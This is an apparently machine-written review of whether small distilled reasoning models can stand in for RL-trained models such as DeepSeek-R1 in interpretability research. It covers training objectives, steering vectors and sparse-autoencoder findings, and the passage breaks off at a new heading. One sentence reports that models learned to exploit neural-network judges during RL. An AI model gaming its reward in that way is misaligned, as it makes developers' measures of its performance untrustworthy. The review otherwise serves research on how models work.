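# Distilled and Reinforcement-Trained Reasoning Models as Research Proxies

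## Distilled and reinforcement-trained reasoning models, and what a proxy is for

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. On hard problems in mathematics and programming, it can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and it often contains checks, changes of plan and returns to earlier steps. OpenAI announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone can download.

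Developers have two main ways of giving a model this habit. With reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. With distillation, developers collect traces from a model that already reasons well (the teacher) and train another, usually smaller model (the student) to reproduce them. Both methods usually start from a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained on general text but has had no training aimed at reasoning.

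The difference matters because much of the research on the internals and safety of reasoning models uses small students, while the large systems it is meant to explain got much of their reasoning from RL. A research proxy is a model that researchers study in place of another. Whether a student is a good proxy depends first on what each kind of training does.

### Learning from traces

Distillation in its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's text. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

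$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

This is the loss on one example, and training averages it over all examples. Here *x* is the question, and the *y* terms are the *T* tokens of the teacher's response, the trace followed by the final answer. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the student assigned it 0.01. Training changes the weights to lower the sum, which raises the probability the student assigns to the teacher's response.

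Correctness affects training only when developers choose the examples and discard the teacher's failed attempts, because the formula has no term for whether an answer is right. The formula also weights every token equally, so a habitual "wait" counts as much as a token in a decisive step of algebra. The student always trains on text it didn't generate, which researchers call off-policy training. It learns to continue the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Yu and colleagues list this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the intrinsic limits of plain SFT.

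### Learning from rewards

The RL that made the current reasoning models is mostly RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a match with the known solution, scores each answer. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sets out in full. For each question the model samples a group of *G* answers. Each answer gets a reward *r*, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

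$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model samples eight answers, two of which are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the other six.

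A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. If one is right, its advantage is about +3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, so what RL can teach depends on what the model can already do occasionally. Developers take this into account when selecting questions. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team filtered the multimodal questions for the RL stage of Alibaba's vision-language models by sampling 16 answers to each from an early version of its largest model and discarding every question on which all 16 were wrong.

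The full GRPO objective puts two brakes on the update. Write ρ for the ratio between an answer's probability under the new weights and its probability under the weights that produced it. For each answer in the group, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

and averages over the group. Clipping removes the incentive to move an answer's probability very far in one update. The second term is a penalty on divergence from a reference copy of the model. In DeepSeek's runs both brakes were light: β was 0.001, the company replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, and in the first RL stage of R1 it set ε to 10. The small β and the moving reference let the trained model drift a long way from its base over thousands of steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason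 for updating the reference at all.

RL differs from SFT in two ways that follow from the formulas. RL trains on text the model itself generates, so it is on-policy. Its feedback is also sparser, because a 6,000-token SFT example provides 6,000 targets, while an RL attempt of the same length receives one score.

### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first applied this method with no imitation beforehand, a procedure known as RL from base. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. A short template specified one pair of tags for the model's reasoning and another for its answer, but gave no guidance on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right format. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as a judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

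The resulting model, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer. DeepSeek counted ten words that signal reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000.

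R1-Zero's reasoning may have come partly from imitation. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. As a check, the company ran the same kind of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, before o1 was released. The trained version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is fair evidence that RL can develop long reasoning without traces from another model, but it doesn't show how much such traces contributed to R1-Zero.

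R1-Zero was awkward to read and mixed English with Chinese inside a single trace. To get a usable product, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. *Cold start.* The company sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators and another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote them in a conversational first-person style. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these examples.
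2. *RL for reasoning.* GRPO ran much as before, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. *Rejection sampling and SFT.* DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from the stage-two model, kept only correct ones, and filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others, on writing, factual questions, translation and the like, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
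4. *RL for general use.* In 1,700 further steps, rule-based rewards covered reasoning, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference rewards came in only for the last 400 steps.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report scores after every stage. On AIME 2024, the scores were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. The cold start made the model worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, the next two stages recovered the loss, and the last stage hardly changed the score. The last stage did change the model's behaviour towards users, raising its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which responses people would prefer, from 62.1 to 87.6.

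According to *DeepSeek-R1*, both rounds of SFT started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1 does not use the weights that RL produced in stage two. Instead, the base model learned to imitate text generated with those weights, then went through 1,700 steps of further RL. R1 is therefore a mixed-recipe model that acquired a good part of its reasoning through something very like distillation.

### The six students

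DeepSeek also used the data from stage three to fine-tune six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, producing the R1-Distill models. The dataset has 804,745 examples, including about 395,000 on mathematics and 211,000 on code. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so one pass covers about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained each model for two to three passes.

| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
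|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 |

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o, a strong 2024 OpenAI model that did not reason at length, scored 9.3% on the same AIME, so even the smallest student was well ahead of it in competition mathematics. Unlike the other students, the largest started from a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

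The word "teacher" is slightly inaccurate here. DeepSeek describes the examples as R1's output, but the reasoning traces came from the stage-two checkpoint, and some of the remaining data came from DeepSeek-V3's training set. The full-sized model closest to a student is therefore R1 after stage three, which had learned from the same examples by the same method. The students did not go through the last stage, which included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

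DeepSeek trained its distilled models with SFT alone, saying it wanted to demonstrate distillation. It left the RL stage to other researchers but noted that RL could raise performance substantially. The most studied small reasoning models therefore lack an RL stage because of DeepSeek's goal, not because anyone had found that RL wouldn't help.

### DeepSeek's comparison of the two methods

DeepSeek tested whether RL would work as well as distillation for a small model. It trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions, then compared the result with the distilled student trained from the same base model.

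| Benchmark | RL from base | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single answer (%) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 (%) | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled student scored higher on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on AIME and by 17 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation gives small models better results for the compute used, but that surpassing the best existing systems may still require stronger base models and more RL.

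This is persuasive as a guide to building small models, but it is a lopsided comparison of training methods. The student benefited from RL on a model about twenty times its size, while the RL-trained model had only its own attempts to learn from. It was also not a strictly matched comparison, in which the models share a base, size and training questions and differ only in method, because the student's data included writing and translation and the RL run's did not.

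The RL figure also comes from a single run by a single team. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes an open reproduction from the same 32-billion-parameter base that beat DeepSeek's RL model on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond with a tenth of the training steps. This suggests the original run was inefficient, but RL still trails distillation at this size. A more important limitation for the use of proxies is that benchmark scores, even identical ones, cannot show whether two models work alike inside.

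### Why researchers study students

The students are popular partly because DeepSeek offered them for this purpose. Guo and colleagues hope the distilled models will help others understand the mechanisms of long reasoning.

Cost accounts for most of the remaining reasons to use a smaller model as a proxy. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics processor, while R1 at the same precision would need about 1.3 terabytes. Interpretability work multiplies these demands because it involves recording or altering what happens at many layers, for traces thousands of tokens long, over hundreds or thousands of prompts. Most groups also can't afford to train a full-sized model again under altered conditions. R1-Zero alone took about 101,000 hours of processor time, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000.

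Outside researchers also have more access to the distilled models than to closed commercial systems, where they see only text, and sometimes only part of it. The distilled models have open weights, and so do most of the models they started from, so researchers can compare them before and after distillation. They also keep the architecture of Qwen or Llama, so software written for those families works on them with little change.

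Most of that software relies on a few basic ideas. As a model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text or the task, such as the model expressing doubt. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This gives them candidate features without having to guess in advance what to look for. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs. If adding it makes the model turn back and retry more often, and subtracting it makes the model do so less often, that is evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour. A *circuit* is a set of components, such as particular attention heads (the parts of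 the network that move information between positions in the text), and the connections between them that carry out one computation.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what these methods have found so far. It reports that reasoning behaviours correspond to directions that researchers can interpret and steer. Steering works best once the model has finished setting up the problem, and steering too strongly can make the model revert to its original behaviour.

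All of these objects are specific to one set of weights. Researchers can't add a steering vector from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to R1, because the two models' layers have different widths. More general claims might carry over, such as "there is a direction that controls backtracking, and it lies in the middle layers", and proxy research depends on their doing so.

### Three things a student may have to stand for

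The bet comes in three versions, and evidence for one of them need not help the others.

**The student stands in for its teacher.** A researcher studies R1-Distill-Llama-8B to learn about R1. The two models share traces and much of their style, but differ in size, architecture, pretraining data and the final RL stage. The last difference may matter most for safety research. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that R1's final stage used a safety reward model DeepSeek trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, and that no comparable safety training is on record for the students. A finding about how a student refuses harmful requests may therefore reflect traces it copied, whereas R1's refusals also reflect a reward.

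**The student stands for an RL-trained model of its own size.** This removes the gap in scale and leaves only the training method in question. DeepSeek's pipeline gives reasons for caution. R1-Zero mixed languages in its traces, but DeepSeek filtered mixed-language traces out of the students' data, so a study of that habit in students would find almost none of it, for reasons unrelated to RL. R1-Zero also tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often because its cold-start examples did. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style of R1's traces mostly reflects its own engineering. A researcher who takes the "I" in an R1-Distill trace as a sign of self-awareness is therefore studying an editorial decision. Neither example concerns the reasoning itself, which could still turn out to be much the same in students and RL-trained models.

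**The student stands for a frontier system.** This use usually motivates the work, and it is the most demanding because the findings must hold across differences in both method and scale, as well as whatever else developers have done since. Hu and colleagues call SFT followed by RL the dominant recipe for today's reasoning models, which suggests that frontier systems resemble R1 more than R1-Zero. But the developers of closed models publish few details of their recipes, so outsiders cannot measure how close the resemblance is. R1 is also dated. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, while current systems work for hours as agents with many kinds of tools.

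A paper relies on all three versions if it examines a student and draws conclusions about "reasoning models" in general, but on none of them if its subject is the student itself, which many people run on their own machines.

### Models that recur in this research

Several small RL-trained models have been available to researchers since March 2025. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), using rule-based rewards and no penalty for diverging from the base model. PPO is older than GRPO and trains a second network to predict how well an answer will turn out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a bias in GRPO's objective tends to make wrong answers longer and longer. It introduces a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, and uses it to train Oat-Zero in 27 hours on eight A100 processors. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applies GRPO directly to ten open base models.

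These results seem at odds with DeepSeek's report that its early attempts at RL on 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no real gain on AIME. The base model may explain part of the difference, because Oat-Zero started from one that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. In any case, cost is a weaker reason to choose a distilled model over an RL-trained one at 7 billion parameters than at R1's size.

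| Model | Starting point | Reasoning training | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill series | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3 models | SFT on about 800,000 examples | Distilled |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B for the 32B version | PPO with rule-based rewards | RL from base |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dr. GRPO on competition mathematics | RL from base |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten open base models | GRPO | RL from base |
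| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL | Mixed recipe |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B base | SFT on teachers' outputs, then on-policy distillation | Distilled, in two phases |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own mixture-of-experts model | SFT and RL, including safety training | Mixed recipe |

QwQ-32B is a different model from QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier release that DeepSeek compared with its own 32-billion-parameter RL run. Qwen3-8B had no RL, but the label "distilled" fits it only loosely. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), in the second phase of distillation the model wrote its own responses and learned to match a larger Qwen3 model's token probabilities on them. Yamaguchi and colleagues say GPT-OSS-20B was trained with RL techniques from the same family as those behind OpenAI's o3, and with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules in its trace, first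 by SFT and then by RL.

Two pairs in the table can help test whether a distilled model can serve as a proxy for an RL-trained model of the same size. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Oat-Zero both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the larger Open-Reasoner-Zero both started from Qwen2.5-32B. The two models in each pair trained on different sets of questions, so a difference between them could come from the data as well as the training method.

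## The case that distilled models are good enough stand-ins

Researchers who study a distilled model to learn about reasoning models in general rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. Distilled and RL-trained models show the same visible behaviours, such as checking earlier steps and backtracking (dropping one approach for another).
2. In distilled models, these behaviours rest on representations that the base model already had.
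3. RL draws on the same representations.
4. Findings about how these behaviours work in distilled models should therefore hold for RL-trained models.

The training method might not matter much if pretraining supplies the components of reasoning, and imitation and RL are two ways of teaching a model to use them. There is direct evidence on the visible behaviours, and direct but mixed evidence on their underlying mechanisms in distilled models. Less is known about what RL draws on, and researchers have mostly assumed that findings from distilled models apply to RL-trained ones.

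### What the traces have in common

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared 100 traces from R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o and listed six behaviours: restating the problem, deducing, recalling knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. They then used GPT-4o to label the sentences that five R1-Distill models and five ordinary models wrote on 100 tasks. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, and the ordinary models averaged 14.4. A larger share of the distilled models' sentences expressed uncertainty, tested examples or backtracked, while the shares for restating and deducing were similar.

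So the students did pick up R1's habits, but they were compared with ordinary models, and the argument needs a comparison with RL-trained ones. *Think or Not?* (2025) comes closer. It tracks measures of uncertainty through the traces on four kinds of reasoning task, and the curves for the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model resemble those for QwQ-32B. However, QwQ-32B had an imitation stage before its RL, which could explain the resemblance. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that a large Qwen3 reasoning model goes through the same four phases as R1: defining the problem, a first long attempt, rounds of reconsideration and a final answer. But neither of those models is a small student. The best evidence that RL alone can produce such habits is still R1-Zero, which had no SFT and used reflective words more often as training went on.

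Two models can share a habit that has little effect on one model's answers, so it also matters which behaviours affect the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured this in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics questions that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, letting the model replace it. They compared the final answers in the two sets, counting a replacement only if it differed in meaning from the original.

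Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, changed the final answers most, while sentences that carried out calculations changed them less. An older method, which interrupts the trace and forces an immediate answer, gives the opposite ranking. Bogdan and colleagues explain that an earlier decision about what to calculate often makes the calculation inevitable. One of their examples asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. Under the newer method, a sentence that leads the model to try another approach would score much higher than the arithmetic that follows it.

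Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly sentences that express planning, doubt or checking. These heads were less focused in the base model, and disabling them reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads. The methods agree only modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences. The sample of twenty traces is also small. However, the resampling method needs only text, so researchers can run it unchanged on an RL-trained model, which makes this one of the easier findings to test for transfer.

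### A backtracking direction in the base model

Venhoff and colleagues went on to look for the behaviours inside three students, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They collected traces on 500 tasks in ten categories, from formal logic to lateral thinking. For each behaviour they computed a steering vector as a difference of means:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(\text{activations where the behaviour occurs}) - \mathrm{mean}(\text{all activations})$$

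The researchers estimated at which layer adding each behaviour's vector would most change the model's next-token predictions. They left out early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular tokens, and chose layers towards the middle, such as layer 12 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. The researchers stopped each response at 1,000 tokens, so the experiment covers only the opening of long traces. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 4,208 tokens.

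This shows that a student has a direction for backtracking, but the direction could have come from either pretraining or distillation. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tried to separate the two. They gathered traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked. They then ran the same traces through both the distilled model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a steering vector from each at layer 10. They used tokens 8 to 13 positions before each backtracking sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence, to capture whatever leads the model to backtrack.

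The base model's vector and the distilled model's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack about as much as adding its own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation taught the model to respond to a signal that was already in the base model.

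They also tested more mundane explanations. Vectors for deduction and for restating the problem had much weaker effects, as did random noise, although noise raised the rate of "wait" somewhat. To check whether the vector worked by directly raising the probability of words such as "wait", they projected it onto the model's output vocabulary and found no significant push towards those words. Vectors from later layers did push towards them, but steered less well.

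The result is good evidence for one shared ingredient of backtracking, but it is much weaker as an account of backtracking as a whole. The direction is active through much of the trace, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent. Ward and colleagues studied only one distilled model, and they call the result an existence proof. The base model's vector also comes from text that the distilled model wrote, so the result shows that the base model can detect when a trace it reads is about to backtrack, which is less than showing that it has a dormant ability to backtrack itself.

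### How small a change is enough

If a student mostly reuses what its base model has, a small change to the weights should be enough to produce much of the improvement. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. In the smallest version, rank 1, the correction is the product of two vectors:

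$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

For an input *x*, the adapter computes a single number, *a*·*x*, and adds that multiple of *b* to the output. Each adapter therefore responds to only one direction in its input and changes the output along only one direction. The researchers attached an adapter to each of the seven weight matrices in all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Together, the 448 adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. They trained the adapters on 1,000 R1 traces and compared the result with a copy of the model whose weights were all trained on the same traces.

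| Benchmark | Original model (%) | Rank-1 adapters (%) | All weights trained (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

The widely quoted range of 73–90% is thus a share of the improvement, and the share of the final score is higher.

A single number per adapter is also easy to inspect. For example, one adapter responded consistently to "Wait". Using a language model as judge, Ward and colleagues rated 22% of the adapter directions as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. They then trained an SAE on all 448 numbers together and rated 62% of its roughly 2,000 features as clear. Many of these features responded to mathematical symbols, formatting or words that steer the reasoning.

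Such a small correction seems unlikely to create complex new mechanisms, so the result favours reuse. But this student isn't an R1-Distill model. It learned from about 10 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what DeepSeek's students trained on, and Ward and colleagues think models trained on larger datasets probably learn circuits that theirs lacks. Their steering experiments with the adapter directions were also inconclusive. Effects became visible only at more than 50 times the normal activation strength, when the model tended to backtrack a great deal.

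### Features that seem to be missing from the base model

Research on the same pair of Llama models has also produced evidence against reuse. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. To find the features involved in reasoning, they picked ten words that are much more common in R1's traces than in worked solutions to the same problems. Their measure, ReasonScore, is high when a feature accounts for a larger share of total activation around those words than elsewhere and responds to many of the ten. They inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to correspond to uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

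Amplifying these features had mixed effects on MATH-500 accuracy. Nine of the 46 raised it by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by at most two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. The researchers tested the best nine, plus one that shortened traces, on further benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where accuracy by majority vote over four answers rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more questions out of 30. Another feature lengthened traces by 14% to 20%, depending on the benchmark. The features clearly affect how the model writes, but the accuracy gains are less certain because the researchers chose nine of the ten features for their MATH-500 scores.

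Galichin and colleagues then asked whether the features existed before distillation. They trained an SAE on the base model's activations on ordinary web text and adapted it in stages to the distilled model, to R1's traces, or to both. At each stage, they counted a feature as present if the new SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

| Model and text at the last stage | Of the 46 checked features (%) | Of all 200 candidates (%) |
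|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0 | 6 |
| Distilled model, ordinary text | 0 | 9 |
| Base model, reasoning traces | 4 | 17 |
| Distilled model, reasoning traces (traces introduced first) | 60 | 78 |
| Distilled model, reasoning traces (distilled model introduced first) | 51 | 73 |

The paper concludes that the features emerge only with reasoning training. The zero for the base model is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method also found none of the 46 features in the distilled model when that model read ordinary text, even though all 46 came from the distilled model. The fairer comparison is between the two models reading traces, where the gap is still large, at 4% against 51% or 60%.

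Both Llama results could be right. The backtracking vector is one broad direction, averaged over many moments, while an SAE splits activations into thousands of narrow ones. Distillation could keep the broad direction while adding or rotating narrow ones. The threshold for a match also matters, since the base and distilled backtracking vectors, at 0.74, would barely have met it. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) also provides mixed evidence. It describes reasoning as a series of switches between a few internal states and finds that fine-tuning reorganises those switches in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But transplanting the new dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems, so the base models could use them. The claim that distilled models reuse the base model's representations is therefore well supported for some representations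 but doubtful as a general statement.

### Reasoning or its vocabulary?

All the feature-based work faces a further problem. Reasoning traces are full of stock phrases, and a feature that only detects "wait" will look like a reasoning feature in any comparison of traces with ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that SAEs are especially prone to this mistake. Their simplified model splits a reasoning activation into a fixed cue and a variable remainder:

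$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here *v*₁ is the direction of the cue, such as a recurring word, and *g* is spread at random over many other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. A common type of SAE is trained with a penalty λ on the size of each activation, to keep few features active. In this model, the penalty shrinks every component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, there are 100 other directions, and λ/2 is 0.3. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, so only about one in 370 survives, and the SAE loses more than 99% of the squared length of the remainder, which represents the reasoning.

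Ma and colleagues tested real features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Galichin and colleagues' own SAE. In each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activate it most strongly into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination. For the distilled Llama, 77% did on one reasoning dataset and 59% on the other.

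They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed what each feature might be detecting and looked for evidence that it was not detecting reasoning. It wrote ordinary text that activated the feature strongly, and paraphrased reasoning traces so that they kept their meaning but barely activated it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out".

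This standard is severe because a feature has to stay inactive on every imitation of reasoning and active through every paraphrase, against an adversary with up to ten rounds of attempts. Ma and colleagues also chose their candidates with a measure other than ReasonScore, so they did not specifically test the 46 features. Still, a score built on ten words seems at least as vulnerable to the problem, and anyone who calls a single SAE feature a reasoning feature now bears the burden of proof.

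Much of the evidence holds up despite the critique. Ma and colleagues accept that SAE features can be useful for steering, and they do not rule out that reasoning is spread over many features. Neither Bogdan and colleagues' resampling results nor the benchmark scores of the rank-1 adapters depend on features, although the labels that a language model gave to the adapters' features deserve the same suspicion as other SAE labels. The critique applies in part to the backtracking vector. The vector doesn't directly promote the word "wait", and it comes from tokens before the model backtracks, which suggests it isn't just a word detector. But Ward and colleagues measured its effect by counting "wait" and "hmm" in the output. They checked this count against human and GPT-4o judgements and found it acceptable, but the count can't show whether the extra backtracking involved any useful reasoning.

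### From students to RL-trained models

Some evidence supports the claim that RL also draws on the base model's representations. Hu and colleagues describe research in which base models that already tended to verify and backtrack gained from RL, while models without these habits gained little from the same training. More directly, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered base models and closed about 76% of the gap to RL-trained models, but only 11% of the gap to distilled ones. This result strengthens the claim about RL but weakens the matching claim about distillation, and the argument for stand-ins needs both.

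Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would follow only if distillation and RL also connected shared representations to the rest of the network in similar ways. Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version share a backtracking direction, but activating it produces backtracking in only one of them, so two models can share a representation and use it differently. Experiments on distilled models alone can't show whether RL makes similar connections. One direct test would be to add the base model's vector to an RL-trained model built on the same base.

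Researchers often assume that findings from distilled models carry over to RL-trained ones. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) describe their subject as the thinking mechanisms of DeepSeek-R1, but run their steering experiments on models distilled from it. Hu and colleagues' survey draws on the backtracking and rank-1 results, both from models trained by imitation, and concludes that "RL-trained models learn when to activate" abilities already in the base model. That may be true, but evidence from imitation-trained models can't establish it.

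Distilled models are more reasonable stand-ins for some findings than for others. Broad findings, such as the outsized influence of planning sentences, could easily hold under a different training method because they concern how a long trace leads to an answer. Findings about a particular direction, layer or set of features depend more on how training changed the weights, so they need to be checked on an RL-trained model before they are assumed to apply to such models.

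### Studying students for their own sake

Another practical defence is that distilled models are worth studying in their own right, because many of the small reasoning models people use are distilled, including the R1-Distill series and Qwen3-8B. Someone who runs one of these models has good reason to want to know what makes it backtrack, which steps decide its answers and how to steer it, whether or not the findings apply to a frontier system.

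In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, partly because its size makes interpretability research affordable. They compared the model's features when it writes a reasoning trace and when it answers directly. Suppressing three highly active features during the trace damaged the model's mathematical formatting and the boxed form of its final answers. Suppressing one of the three also made its text longer and more repetitive. These side effects are directly relevant to developers who want to shorten this model's traces by suppressing features.

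However, the practical defence alone supports conclusions only about the student model a paper studies. Conclusions about distilled models as a class need further evidence, since even Qwen3-8B and the R1-Distill models had different training recipes.

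## The case that imitation produces a different kind of model

The opposing view is that the two training signals may produce different kinds of model. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so it can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. Imitation raises the probability of whatever text the developers supply, so a student model might pick up habits that RL would never have given the same base model. It might also copy the appearance of a teacher's habit without what made the habit useful. Either would make the student a doubtful proxy for an RL-trained model.

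### A one-in-a-million strategy

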